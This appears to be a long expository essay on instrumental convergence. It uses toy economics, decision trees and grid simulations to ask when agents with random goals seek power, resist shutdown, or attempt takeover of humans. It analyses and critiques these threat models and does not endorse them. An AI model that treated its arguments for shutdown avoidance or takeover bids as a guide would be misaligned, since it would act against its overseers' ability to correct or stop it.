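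Suppose two people own identical orchards. Each has 100 to spend now, or can plant trees with it and receive 120 next year. One owner wants to spend everything this year and the other wants to save. Both can borrow or lend at 5 per cent interest, so 120 next year is worth 120/1.05, or about 114, today. The impatient owner plants the trees, borrows 114 against the harvest and spends it now, which is better than spending 100. The patient owner also plants, because 120 next year is better than the 105 she would get by lending the money. They make the same investment and disagree only about when to spend the proceeds.

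In the gather-first rule, each agent had its own *d*. The loan market replaces these with a single interest rate, so all the owners make the same calculation. This result is stronger than showing that a majority of random agents agree, because everyone who wants more to spend makes the same choice. It holds only for owners who care solely about what they can spend, since someone who hates orchards may refuse to plant one at any interest rate.

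Fisher's argument depends on a perfect market. *The Theory of Interest* assumes that each person is too small a part of the market to affect the rate, so no one's borrowing hinders anyone else. Suppose instead that the owners can lend at 5 per cent but must pay 25 per cent to borrow. The impatient owner could then raise only 120/1.25 = 96 against the harvest, which is less than the 100 she already has, so she spends her money instead of planting. The patient owner still plants. *Shareholders' unanimity with incomplete markets* reports a similar split within firms. If doubling a firm's inputs doubles its output, the shareholders agree on how much to invest unless some of them have reached their borrowing limits.

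Owners can also disagree when a plan's payoff is uncertain. Suppose a firm must choose between a plan that pays 100 in a wet year and one that pays 100 in a dry year. One shareholder is a farmer who fears drought, and another is a seaside hotel owner who fears rain. If a promise of 1 in a wet year sells for 0.50 and a promise of 1 in a dry year sells for 0.45, the wet plan is worth 50 and the dry plan 45. Even the farmer then prefers the wet plan, because she can sell its proceeds for 50 and buy about 111 of dry-year income, more than the 100 the dry plan would pay. If nobody trades such promises, the farmer wants the dry plan and the hotel owner wants the wet one.

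In *Shareholder Unanimity*, Zierhut and Hara (2025) survey fifty years of work on when shareholders agree about a firm's plans. Shareholders agree on the value of any plan whose payoffs they could reproduce with assets on the market. Other plans have no market price, so each shareholder values them according to her own circumstances. "Maximise profit" then has no single meaning, although shareholders may still agree in some special cases.

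These cases show that a resource is convergent largely because people can exchange it. If they can swap any kind of income for any other at fixed prices, more wealth helps them whatever their goals. Without such exchange, the same change in income may be a gain for one goal and a loss for another, much as Tarsney warns that one can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give.

### A shared road with different exits

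Owners in a perfect market choose the same investments but can spend the proceeds however they like. In turnpike theory, agents with different destinations take the same path for most of the way and separate near the end. The economists Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow named it in 1958 after the American word for a toll motorway. A driver who is going far enough benefits from a detour to the motorway, even if the motorway doesn't lead straight to the destination.

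In their theory, the destination is the mix of capital goods that an economy wants at a distant date. The best path first moves towards the mix that grows fastest, stays close to it for most of the period, and turns towards the wanted mix near the end. Later economists proved that, under suitable conditions, the time spent away from the fastest-growing mix stays below a fixed limit, however long the period is.

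Suppose a workshop has machines that can make boats, pianos or more machines. In a year, a machine can make ten boats or do 40 per cent of the work of building another machine. The owner wants as many boats as possible by a certain date and doesn't care when the workshop makes them. Using a machine to build boats this year adds ten boats to the total, while using it to build machines multiplies the number of boats it can lead to from next year until that date by 1.4.

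| Years left | Boats per machine if it builds machines this year | Boats per machine if it builds boats this year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 14 | 20 |
| 3 | 28 | 30 |
| 4 | 42 | 40 |
| 5 | 58.8 | 52 |

The owner should build machines until three years are left and then switch to boats. Someone who wanted pianos would switch at the same time, even if a machine could make only two pianos a year, because every number in the table would shrink by the same factor.

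With twenty years to go, the two owners do the same thing for the first seventeen. An observer could predict this without knowing either goal, but couldn't tell the owners apart until the last three years. The owners would act the same for ninety-seven years if they had a hundred left, and would differ from the start if they had only three.

The example meets all the conditions for a bottleneck. Machines serve both goals, they can be used to make either product, the owner never has too many of them, and they repay their cost before the deadline. If boat-making machines couldn't make pianos or piano-making machines, the two owners would make different choices in the first year, however distant the deadline.

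## Trade-offs, near-total power and other agents

A workshop owner who builds more machines can later make more boats or more pianos. Few choices improve an agent's prospects like this whatever its goal. The shuttle to the railway station let the traveller choose between the coast and the hills, but taking it meant giving up the lake. To predict how random agents handle such trade-offs, an observer needs a way to tell which of two positions gives an agent more power when each offers something the other lacks.

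Tarsney treats power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries over outcomes. He works with decision trees, in which choices and chance events lead to a final outcome. The agent cares only about that outcome, whereas Turner and colleagues assume that it collects rewards along the way. Tarsney defines "wider range" in four ways and proves how strongly agents with random goals favour power under each definition.

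### Four ways to have more power

A triangle with the coast, the lake and the hills at its corners can show every possible lottery over those three outcomes. A corner stands for certainty of one place, the middle of a side for a fair coin toss between two, and the centre for equal chances of all three. The lotteries open to a traveller form a shape inside the triangle. If she can get two lotteries, she can also get any lottery on the line between them by tossing a weighted coin to choose between the two, so the shape has no holes or dents.

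| Kind of power | How the smaller shape fits into the larger one | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | It fits as it stands | Strict |
| Interiority | It fits as it stands, with room to spare on every side | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | It fits once the corners change places | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | It fits once the corners change places, with room to spare on every side | Strict |

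Suppose one ticket office sells tickets to the coast and the lake, and another sells tickets to the coast, the lake and the hills. The first office offers one side of the triangle and the second offers all of it, so the second gives more power by inclusion. A third of random travellers like the hills best and go to the second office. The rest can get their favourite at either office and toss a coin, so half of them also go to the second. In total, two-thirds of travellers choose the second office.

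Proposition 1 shows that, in general, an agent never prefers the smaller position, because she could do everything in the larger one that she could do in the smaller. For any lottery available only in the larger position, some goal ranks it above everything in the smaller one, and so do all goals close enough to that goal. Tarsney's conditions rule out no goals, so some random agents will strictly prefer the larger position, though there may be very few of them.

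Requiring the smaller position to lie in the interior of the larger one removes the ties. In the traveller's case, the raffle ticket is the centre of the triangle and the free pick is the whole triangle. Whatever lottery an agent would choose in the smaller position, the larger one lets her move a little probability from an outcome she likes less to one she likes more. Only an agent who is indifferent between all the outcomes gains nothing, which is why Proposition 2 gives absolute convergence.

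These two relations can't compare the lake bus with the shuttle, because a corner of the triangle doesn't lie on the opposite side. Since random goals are equally likely to favor any of the three places, Tarsney allows corners to be swapped, much as Turner and colleagues swapped their two rooms. If the lake and the coast are swapped, the bus leads to one of the places the shuttle can reach.

Proposition 3 gives only weak convergence for permuted inclusion, because the extra lotteries may appeal only to agents who have already made up their minds. Tarsney's counterexample works like this:

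| Ticket | Coast | Lake | Hills |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| B, first version | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| B, second version | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Buyers of B can choose between its two versions. Swapping the coast and the lake turns A into the first version of B, so in that sense B offers everything A does and more. Random travellers still split evenly between A and B, because B attracts only those who prefer the lake to the coast, and they would have bought it without the second version.

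Most goals again favour the more flexible of two options if the other option, once its outcomes are swapped, fits strictly inside the range the flexible one allows. Suppose one ticket gives a traveller an 80 per cent chance of the lake and 10 per cent each for the coast and the hills. Another gives 70 per cent for the coast and 5 per cent for each of the others, and lets her divide the remaining 20 points among the three as she likes. Swapping the lake and the coast in the first ticket gives 80 per cent for the coast and 10 per cent for each of the others. She can match those odds with the second ticket by adding 10 points to the coast and 5 to each of the others, and because all three additions are above zero, she can also shift the odds slightly in any direction.

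Convergence can't be absolute, because a traveller who badly wants the lake still takes the rigid ticket. If the values are 10, 6 and 0, three of the six ways of assigning them favour the rigid ticket and three favour the flexible one. If they are 10, 9.5 and 0, four favour the flexible one. The additional case is the traveller who values the lake at 10 and the coast at 9.5. She hardly minds which of the two she gets, so the 20 spare points are enough to make her choose the flexible ticket. Proposition 4 shows that Tarsney's conditions always leave some chance of goals like hers, where the two positions are close enough in value for the extra room to change the choice.

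### Survival, information and money

Tarsney uses inclusion and interiority to derive some of the familiar convergent means. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, so only one lottery is open to it. If it could get the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival gives it at least as much power. If surviving would also let it shift that lottery's probabilities slightly in any direction, every agent that isn't indifferent between the outcomes will choose to survive.

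Gallow's random agents are far more reckless because they can care about being dead in itself, and no living agent can bring about a world in which it is dead now. Tarsney admits to "a modicum of idealization" in assuming that an idle agent leaves the world just as a dead one would. For example, operators may treat a machine that is still running differently from one that has stopped.

Information works in a similar way. Suppose one of two doors leads to the coast and the other to the hills, and the traveller doesn't know which is which. Whichever door she picks, she has an even chance of reaching either place. If she can look first, she can choose the coast or the hills with certainty, or keep the even chance by ignoring what she saw. Looking widens her options from a single point to a whole side of the triangle. The argument requires that she loses nothing by looking and that looking doesn't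 change what lies behind the doors.

Money, energy and computing power fit interiority if they raise an agent's chances of success whatever its goal. Tarsney says this takes more idealisation than the other two cases. Even a resource that is a bottleneck for most goals is of little use to someone whose goal is to own nothing.

Gallow had warned that results of this kind can be true but uninteresting. If "power" means being able to pursue one's ends without incurring costs, then of course it is useful. Free birthday candles are useful too, but nobody concludes from this that superintelligent machines will hoard them.

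Tarsney replies that his propositions also have implications for how much risk an agent would accept to gain power. Suppose the traveller with values 10, 6 and 0 has the raffle ticket, which is worth 5.33 to her. Someone offers to exchange it for a free pick, but the exchange may go wrong and leave her in the hills. She should accept the offer if the risk of that is below about 47 per cent. Under interiority, every agent that isn't indifferent would run some risk to gain power, though the size of the risk depends on the goal.

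He accepts that real choices rarely satisfy inclusion or interiority, because nearly every act closes off something that another would have left open. He compares these conditions to the ones in theorems about free information or endlessly repeated games, which are useful even though information is never completely free and no game repeats forever. That defence works for choices that nearly satisfy the conditions, but not for real trade-offs.

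### Two kinds of power that no scale can rank

Suppose three outcomes are possible and an agent can take one of two branches. On the first branch, it can remove any one outcome, which leaves the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. On the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, which leaves 1/5 for each of the others.

| Agent's values | Removing one outcome | Raising one outcome |
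|---|---|---|
| Content with two of the three (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 4/5 |
| Wants only one (1, 0, 0) | 1/2 | 3/5 |

Which branch is better depends on how easy the agent is to please. An agent that is easy to please mainly wants to avoid the outcome it dislikes, so it takes the branch that lets it remove an outcome. An agent that is hard to please wants the best possible chance of its favourite, so it takes the branch that lets it raise an outcome's probability.

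The choice depends on how much the agent likes its second-best outcome. If the best is worth 1, the worst 0 and the middle one *m*, removing the worst gives (1 + *m*)/2 and raising the best gives 3/5 + *m*/5. Removing the worst is better whenever *m* is above 1/3. Tarsney's conditions don't determine how often that happens. They can hold when nearly all random agents are easy to please and when nearly all are hard to please. So no ranking of these two branches is even weakly convergent (Proposition 5). A scale that ranks every pair of positions must rank this pair too, so no such scale can predict what random agents will do in general.

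A numerical measure doesn't avoid the problem. One that Tarsney considers takes every set of outcomes, finds the highest probability the agent could give each set, and averages these probabilities. Here the measure is about 0.69 for the removing branch and 0.65 for the raising branch, yet in a population of agents that each want a single outcome, every agent takes the raising branch.

Stronger assumptions about goals can settle the case. If the three values are independent draws from a uniform distribution, *m* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and two-thirds of agents choose to remove. Under Gallow's conditions, *m* is distributed symmetrically around 1/2, so at least half of agents do. An observer who expects single-minded machines should predict the opposite. Tarsney concludes that a notion of power derived from first principles will either leave some positions unranked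 or fail to predict what agents choose.

### When nearly everything is within reach

The difficulty shrinks when one option is close to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power, whether easy or hard to please, can have its favourite outcome, so no other position can be better for it.

Near-absolute power is almost as good as absolute power. If an agent can give any outcome a probability of at least 95 per cent, no alternative can be better for it by more than 5 per cent of the difference in value between its best and worst outcomes. An easy-to-please agent might still choose the power to rule out one outcome for certain, because that gives it an expected utility of 1, while near-absolute power over the three outcomes could give it 0.975. But it would lose very little by choosing near-absolute power instead,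 whereas an agent that wants a single outcome would go from 0.5 to at least 0.95.

So far, agents have been able to gain power without losing anything. Tarsney thinks the most useful calculation would be how often random agents seek power when their chance of success is limited and failure would leave them much worse off. He leaves it to future work, but a simple version is possible. Suppose an agent can keep its present outcome or make a bid for power. The bid succeeds with probability *p*, in which case the agent can have the best of *k* other outcomes. If it fails, the agent gets an outcome worth 0, the worst possible value. The values of all the other outcomes, including the present one, are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

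The agent makes the bid if *p* times the best of the *k* outcomes is worth more than what it has now. Its present outcome is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, so the probability of a bid is the average of *p* times the best of *k* draws:

P(bid) = p × k/(k + 1)

The table compares this with two other populations. In one, each agent values one outcome out of ten at 1 and the rest at 0. In the other, each agent is content with nine of the ten and values the remaining one at 0.

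| Chance of success | One other outcome, uniform values | Nine other outcomes, uniform values | Nine others, agent wants only one of the ten | Nine others, agent is content with nine of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 9% | 90% | 10% |
| 50% | 25% | 45% | 90% | 10% |
| 90% | 45% | 81% | 90% | 10% |

With uniform values, the share of agents who bid for nearly everything is a little below their chance of success. An agent among strong rivals has a lower chance of success and less to win, and both make it less likely to bid. Four in five agents bid when they have a 90 per cent chance of winning nine outcomes, compared with one in twenty when they have a 10 per cent chance of winning one.

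The last two columns are more extreme. Most agents that want a single outcome have nothing to lose, so they gamble at any odds. The easily pleased agents mostly have what they want already, so they don't gamble even when success is nearly certain. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith assumes that a rational AI attempts a takeover only if it sees a realistic chance of success. That is reasonable for an agent with something to lose, but most agents in the table that want a single outcome would try even with a one-in-a-thousand chance.

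Tarsney expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents unless they already have good prospects or would have to risk or give up a great deal to pursue it. He thinks convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what agents will do in a world of many strong rivals. Even the most powerful people today can't hope for absolute control, and pursuing power is risky and rules out attractive alternatives such as a quiet private life.

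An agent might also have an intrinsic dislike of seizing power. Thorstad says that few people seek world domination, partly because they would fail, but also because most find the prospect unappealing. Tarsney agrees that such aversions would rule out absolute convergence, since there is no limit to how strongly an agent might dislike a particular act. He doubts that they would affect the weaker grades of convergence, because an observer who knows nothing about an agent should think it as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it. People are not equally likely to be either, so Thorstad's remark is a reason to ask where an agent's goals came from before treating them as random.

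### When one agent's gain is another's loss

None of this shows whether an agent that gains power takes it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, and they are all so meek that if any one asked for different toppings, the others would agree. Each then has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's.

Each person's power depends on how the others would respond. If two of them want different toppings and neither will give way, they can't both have the power to decide. Tarsney suggests that power is at least partly rivalrous in such cases, meaning that one person can have it only if another lacks the power to prevent what she wants. He leaves open exactly when this happens.

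*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Stavrianos, 2021) considers games in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total, so one player's gain is another's loss. A player's power is the average reward she could get across her possible goals if she chose the best reply for each one while everyone else's strategy stayed fixed. The sum of the players' power is never below the fixed total, and equals it only at a Nash equilibrium, where every player is already making her best reply.

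For example, suppose two players each show heads or tails. The first wins a point from the second if the coins match and loses a point if they don't, so their rewards always add up to 0. If both always show heads, the first can win every round by continuing and the second could win every round by switching to tails, so each has a power of 1, for a sum of 2. If both show heads 70 per cent of the time, each could average 0.4 points a round, for a sum of 0.8. If both show heads half the time, neither can average more than 0.

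Better play makes power scarcer because it leaves opponents fewer mistakes to exploit. One reader of the post found this obvious, but Turner, who supervised the project, had at first expected the players' total power to stay constant. The result fits the pizza case, where each of several people can get their way as long as most of them don't insist.

A follow-up paper, *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* (2021), places games on a range from constant-sum games, the extreme of opposition, to games in which all the players want the same thing. Agents with independent random goals are somewhere in between. Suppose two agents each assign independent uniform values between 0 and 1 to the same three outcomes, and one of them gets to choose. The chooser averages 3/4. The other agent loses the chance to choose but still averages 1/2, the same as if the outcome were random, because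 the chooser's goals are independent of hers rather than opposed to them.

An average outcome is not a disaster for an agent with random values, but the present world suits people far better than an average arrangement of matter would. An indifferent agent with near-total power could therefore do people great harm without opposing them.

Other agents also complicate the idea that power means having more options. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In a discussion of Stavrianos's post, Turner pointed out that a driver gains a great advantage if her opponent is convinced she will tear off her steering wheel. She then has fewer acts available, but her opponent has to swerve. In Tarsney's terms, she has given up the lottery in which she swerves safely and gained one in which she wins, so inclusion doesn't rank the two positions. Turner left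 such moves outside the theory.

### Two agents in a maze

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, simulated what happens to power when two agents share an environment. The environments were small grids where an agent moves one cell at a time or stays where it is. They measured power using Turner and colleagues' POWER, which is how well an agent could do on average across many goals.

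The first simulations placed a single agent in a maze. When the agent looked barely one step ahead, it had the most POWER at junctions, wherever they were in the maze. A far-sighted agent, with a discount rate of 0.99, had the most POWER in a few cells near the middle, from which it could reach the whole maze quickly. If far-sighted agents all value the same few cells, they may end up competing for them, but a simulation with one agent can't show that.

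The two-agent version has a human, H, and an AI, A. For each of many randomly drawn goals, H learns the best way to behave while A moves at random. Harris and Suo then freeze H's behaviour and let A learn the best response to it. This represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that their behaviour is effectively fixed. It also keeps POWER from depending on which Nash equilibrium the players reach when a game has several.

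The main result is a correlation between H's POWER and A's POWER across all the positions the two can occupy. It is positive if the same positions are good for both agents and negative if positions that are good for one are bad for the other. On a three-by-three grid, the correlation was 1 when the agents had identical goals and about −0.5 when their goals were independent. When the two cases were mixed, the correlation in POWER rose to 0 once the correlation between goals reached about 0.2, although that figure depends on how the cases are mixed.

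The larger experiment used a maze of 31 cells, which gives 31 × 31 = 961 joint positions. Harris and Suo ran it with short-sighted agents (a discount rate of 0.1) and far-sighted ones (0.99), and then forbade the agents from occupying the same cell. All the goals were independent.

| Agents | Can share a cell | Can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted | −0.32 | −0.45 |

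Blocking reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents because both lost options when they stood next to each other and so did better apart. It increased the conflict between far-sighted agents because the maze had a dead-end corridor, and A had its highest POWER where it could soon trap H inside. This advantage appeared rather suddenly as the discount rate rose above about 0.9.

Harris and Suo summarize the series by saying that agents with unrelated goals tend to compete unless somebody tries to align them. The example of the human trapped in the corridor supports this. The negative correlations in the runs without blocking need closer examination, because those agents could walk through each other.

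This happens because of how the experiment defines goals. Each agent has a separate random value for every *pair* of positions, so H may value a corner highly while A is in the middle and very little once A has moved. In a one-step example, H has two possible moves and chooses the one with the better average result over everything A might do. If A has only one move, H gets the better of two random values, which averages 0.667. If A has two moves, H can't tell which one is coming and averages only 0.617. The second move raises A's own average from 0.5 to 0.667.

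H loses here because A has become less predictable. A gains nothing from H's loss, and if H knew A's move in advance, H would be back at 0.667. In Harris and Suo's runs without blocking, H likewise did better where A had few options, while H's position made almost no difference to A.

If each agent had cared only about its own position, and the agents could still share cells, neither could have affected the other and the correlation would have been exactly 0. The simulations show most clearly that independent goals lead to conflict when agents can obstruct each other or when each cares about things the other controls. Both conditions are common in the real world, but neither follows from the goals being independent.

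Harris and Suo describe their findings as existence proofs based on a small number of examples. They drew rewards from a uniform distribution and note that real rewards are sparser. In early tests, how A moved while H was learning affected the results fairly strongly. The human's fixed behaviour is perhaps the largest simplification, since people shut in a corridor would change what they do and might bargain.

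### When taking costs more than trading

An agent that wants what others have can often trade for it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that present law makes this hard for AI systems and so makes conflict with humans more likely. They model humans and AIs as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever one side does, the other does better by permanently disempowering it, even though the conflict would be very damaging. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can.

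Some invented payoffs show what such rights could change. Each number is what one side gets.

| What this side does | Other side keeps the peace | Other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the peace, without trade | 3 | 0 |
| Keeps the peace, with trade | 6 | 0 |
| Attacks | 5 | 1 |

Attacking is better in both columns without trade, but with trade, keeping the peace is better as long as the other side does too. Salib and Goldstein think the gains from many small exchanges would far exceed the gains from war, for the same reason economic ties tend to keep countries at peace. But a side that expects an attack still does better to attack, so in this example trade makes peace stable but doesn't guarantee it.

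Trade and law restrain agents with rivals of similar strength far better than they restrain an agent that can already overpower everyone. If winning is worth 1, losing 0 and the present situation *v*, an agent should attack when its chance of winning is above *v*. Suppose contracts and property raise *v* from 0.3 to 0.6. Agents with chances between 30 and 60 per cent now prefer to trade, but one with a 95 per cent chance still attacks. Legal rights also have value only while courts can enforce them, and an agent close to absolute power could ignore them.

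How much an agent would lose by getting rid of others depends on what they add to its options. Because others also force decisions on it, Gallow's bias towards further choices may favour keeping them. Tarsney's measure depends on which lotteries are available to the agent, and a neighbour who keeps asking "are you sure?" creates choices without adding any lotteries. A neighbour who can veto a plan removes lotteries, while one who sells a part the agent can't make adds some. An agent that could make every such part itself would lose nothing by doing without the seller, unless it cared about the seller.

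## How the answer depends on what counts as an option

A neighbour who sells a part adds to an agent's options only if the agent cares about some difference between what it can do with the part and what it could already do. All the results about random agents depend on judgements like this, because they compare acts by the outcomes each leaves open, and somebody has to decide which outcomes count as different.

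In Turner and colleagues' example with two rooms and an off switch, 24 per cent of agents shut down if they maximise average reward and their rewards are independent and uniform. The figure depends on the map, and it is low here because this map represents being off as one state and being on as several.

### Dreamland

Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can never leave. Inside it, the agent can get from any state to any other in one step. Each state stands for some harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep.

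If Dreamland has at least three states, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. The agent arrives in one state, which matches the right doorway, and can then move freely between two others, which match the bench and the window. The theorem that favoured the right room over the left now favours Dreamland over both, at every discount rate. The shares below assume independent uniform rewards and agents that can stay in any Dreamland state.

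| States in Dreamland | Agents that enter it |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary shutdown) | 24% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 97% |

Thorstad uses this to pose a dilemma for anyone who infers from the theorem that AI systems will resist being switched off. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, then the danger has an easy remedy. Developers could build a Dreamland and teach their agents about it, and an agent that resisted being switched off would still agree to enter.

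Alternatively, they might answer that any sophisticated agent would realise that the sheep-counting states are much alike and would value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer but thinks it gives up the method of counting states. If agents would treat a hundred harmless states much as they treat one, we can infer little about whether they will avoid shutdown from the fact that it is a single state.

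Someone who accepts that most agents would enter can reply that the remedy is weaker than it looks. A real machine needs electricity to count sheep, and someone could unplug it. Being unplugged is one outcome and there are a hundred kinds of sheep-counting, so by the same method, most agents inside would rather stay plugged in. An agent that foresaw this might try to secure its power supply before going in. Thorstad rules this out by assuming that nothing outside the network can affect an agent inside it. Agents in Dreamland also do no useful work, so developers would have a reason to keep changing their agents until some stayed out.

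Another reply is that the example favours Dreamland only because the rooms are so small. A machine free to act in the real world can usually count sheep there too, and do much more. The futures outside would then contain a copy of Dreamland, and the theorem would favour staying out. This is a fair answer to the example, but it partly concedes the point, because it works only if the modeller divides the outside world at least as finely as the machine's internal activity, and the theorem doesn't require that.

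The best reply is to keep counting outcomes, but to count two as separate only if agents care about the difference. If every agent gives all hundred sheep-counting states the same value, they count as one outcome, and the share of agents that enter returns to 24 per cent. Likewise, if agents cared only about whether they were on or off, all the spots in both rooms would count as one outcome, and half of random agents would shut down.

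The prediction that agents avoid shutdown requires them to care about more differences between ways of being on than between ways of being off. That is plausible, because a machine can affect the rest of the world only while it is running. But it is a claim about what agents want, and we can't derive it from a description of the environment. Thorstad is right that counting states proves little by itself, though the count can be informative when there is good reason to think that agents care about the differences between the states counted.

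### Outcomes that resemble one another

Most outcomes are neither identical nor completely unrelated. Readers discussing *Instrumental convergence* objected to Gallow's independence condition on the grounds that agents usually value similar outcomes similarly. That need not change the even odds between two one-off acts, but it matters when one act leads to further choices.

Suppose an agent reaches the fork with one outcome on the left and three on the right. All four values are normally distributed with the same average and spread, and the left outcome is unrelated to the others. The three on the right might be hotels in the same seaside town. A correlation of 0.5 between their values means half of the variance in each comes from something they share, such as the sea, and half is specific to each hotel.

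The agent goes left if the left outcome beats all three hotels. If the hotels' values have a correlation of ρ, any two of these three leads have a correlation of (1 + ρ)/2. The formula for the probability that three such variables are all positive then gives

P(right) = 7/8 − 3 × arcsin((1 + ρ)/2) / (4π)

| Correlation among the three outcomes on the right | Agents that go right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
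| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 58% |
| 0.99 | 52% |
| 1 | 50% |

At a correlation of 1, the three hotels are the same outcome under different names, so the fork is an even choice between two outcomes. When the hotels are much alike, adding more of them only slowly raises the share of agents who choose their side of the fork. With a thousand outcomes at a correlation of 0.9, that share is about 77 per cent, hardly more than with three unrelated outcomes. If the thousand were unrelated, it would be 99.9 per cent.

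Similarity doesn't always weaken the preference for the larger branch. If all four outcomes resemble one another equally, 75 per cent of agents still go right, because whatever the outcomes share cancels out of every comparison. If the left outcome is nearly the same as one on the right, and the other two are unrelated to it and to each other, about 83 per cent go right, because half of the agents who like the left outcome like its near-duplicate slightly better.

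For a machine deciding whether to shut down, the result therefore depends on what being off resembles. The majority of goals that favor staying on shrinks if all the ways of staying on are alike and being off is very different. It grows if being off is much like idling and the machine could do many other things. So anyone who argues against convergence by rejecting independence also has to say which outcomes are alike.

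Under Tarsney's conditions, all permutations of a goal are equally likely, so any two outcomes must be as closely related as any other two. This also rules out neighbouring hotels. If there are no ties, the share that goes right is then 75 per cent again.

The swaps in Turner and colleagues' proof have the same limitation. If every agent values all kinds of sheep-counting alike, a swap that moves the value of the right window to a single sheep-counting state produces a goal that no agent has. The count of permutations is still correct, but it includes such goals.

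### When the act is part of the outcome

Agents may also care about how they reach an outcome. Grand worlds allow for this by including the act in the outcome, but the strongest of Tarsney's results then no longer holds.

When only the place matters, every traveller who isn't indifferent between the coast, the lake and the hills chooses the free pick over the raffle ticket. If outcomes also record which ticket was used, "the coast by raffle" and "the coast by free pick" are different outcomes, so there are six outcomes in total, and the two tickets have no lotteries in common. Inclusion and interiority both require the larger position to offer everything the smaller one does, so neither can hold between these two tickets, or between any two acts in a grand world.

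The permuted versions can still hold. If each raffle outcome is swapped with the free-pick outcome for the same place, the raffle's lottery is among those the free pick allows. One technical obstacle is that no set of lotteries that follows a single act has room to spare in *every* direction, because all of them give zero probability to outcomes that record the other act. But in an example in his appendix, Tarsney requires room to spare only among the outcomes that the more powerful position offers, and on that reading the definition still applies. There, the more powerful position is a choice between two outcomes, and the weaker one is a coin toss between two different outcomes.

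On this reading, the guarantee covers only a majority of cases rather than all of them, and the size of that majority depends on how much the traveller cares about the ticket itself. The table assumes that values are normally distributed and the values of different places are unrelated.

| Correlation between a place's value by raffle and by free pick | Travellers who take the free pick |
|---|---|
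| 0 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 88% |
| 0.9 | 96% |
| 1 | 100% |

In the top row, a traveller who loves going to the coast on a free-pick ticket is no more likely than anyone else to like going there on a raffle ticket. This follows from independent values in a grand world, but few real travellers are like this. In the bottom row, travellers don't care which ticket they have, so the original result holds again. The rows in between describe travellers who care mostly about the place and a little about the ticket.

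Tarsney's argument for survival weakens in the same way, because dying and staying alive but idle now lead to different outcomes. If death has only one certain outcome, that outcome is a corner of the range of lotteries, so other lotteries don't surround it on every side. Then only permuted inclusion can favour survival, and it guarantees only weak convergence. The majority for survival may still be large, as it is at the fork where death is the left branch.

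### Acts that change nothing

This kind of majority depends on death leaving fewer outcomes than life. In 2021 Turner asked what happens if goals can distinguish everything an agent does, including acts that have no effect. Turner's example is an agent that looks at a black-and-white picture and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips pixel 1 first, it "dies", meaning the picture never changes again, whatever the agent does.

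A version with four pixels and three flips is small enough to count. An agent that flips pixel 1 first will see only one series of pictures. After any of the other three first flips, it has four options at each of the two remaining steps, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 series. That makes 3 × 16 = 48 series in which it stays alive. The table shows what random agents do if they give each outcome an independent value from the same continuous distribution.

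| What agents can care about | Outcomes after dying | Outcomes after staying alive | Agents that die |
|---|---|---|---|
| The series of pictures | 1 | 48 | 2% |
| Only the last picture, and whether they are alive | 1 | 8 | 11% |
| The series of pictures and every act | 16 | 48 | 25% |

The environment is the same in all three rows. If agents care about the whole series of pictures, dying rules out nearly every possible series. If they care only about the last picture, series that end in the same picture count as one outcome, so staying alive offers fewer distinct outcomes and the preference for it is weaker.

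In the last row, an agent that has died can still try to flip pixels in sixteen different ways, and a random goal gives each way its own value. Each of the four possible first flips now leads to sixteen outcomes, so a quarter of agents choose each one. Most agents still survive, but only because three of the four first flips happen to be safe. Turner concluded that convergence disappears for goals of this kind when the environment involves no chance, and that the best behaviour for such a goal would look like random twitching.

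This seems to conflict with the bias towards further choices in Gallow's game of Take or Wait, where 80 per cent of random agents wait on the first of five days. The outcomes in his game record the agent's choices as well as the prize.

The two results differ because taking a prize ends Gallow's game. An agent that takes the first prize makes no more choices, so taking it leads to only one outcome, while waiting leads to four. If the agent instead had to keep pressing "take" or "wait" on days two, three and four, even after it had its prize, and these useless presses counted as part of the outcome, then taking the first prize would lead to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 outcomes. Waiting would also lead to eight, so only half of random agents would wait.

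Recording acts therefore isn't enough to remove the bias. The bias disappears when every act is followed by the same number of further acts and agents care as much about the useless ones as about any others. Gallow's version models destruction better, since a destroyed machine performs no more acts. Turner's fits a machine disconnected from its controls, which can still issue commands, though they have no effect.

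Computer chess has an uneven tree of this kind. Programmers have found that an engine that gives positions random scores still plays better when it looks further ahead. The highest of many random scores is likely to be in a part of the tree with many positions, so the engine tends to choose moves that keep its own pieces mobile, which is useful in real chess. It would have the same tendency if it gave each sequence of moves its own random score, because some moves would still leave it with more legal moves later than others.

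A modeller can make almost any tree even, though. In the two-room example, the modeller can give the agent the same number of acts in every state, including shutdown, and include in each state a log of everything the agent has done. The number of possible histories over a given number of steps is then the same wherever the agent starts. If these histories have independent values, the agent has as much power when shut down as it has in the right room. Like the hundred kinds of sheep-counting, the log adds distinctions without changing what the agent can do to the world.

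The lesson about similar outcomes applies here too. Suppose that, in the pixel example, the pictures account for nine-tenths of the variance in the value of a history and the acts account for one-tenth. The values of the sixteen ways of twitching after death then have a correlation of 0.9, and about 6 per cent of agents die at the first step. That is closer to the 2 per cent for agents that care only about pictures than to the 25 per cent for agents that value every twitch separately. A small interest in one's own acts therefore weakens convergence but does not eliminate it.

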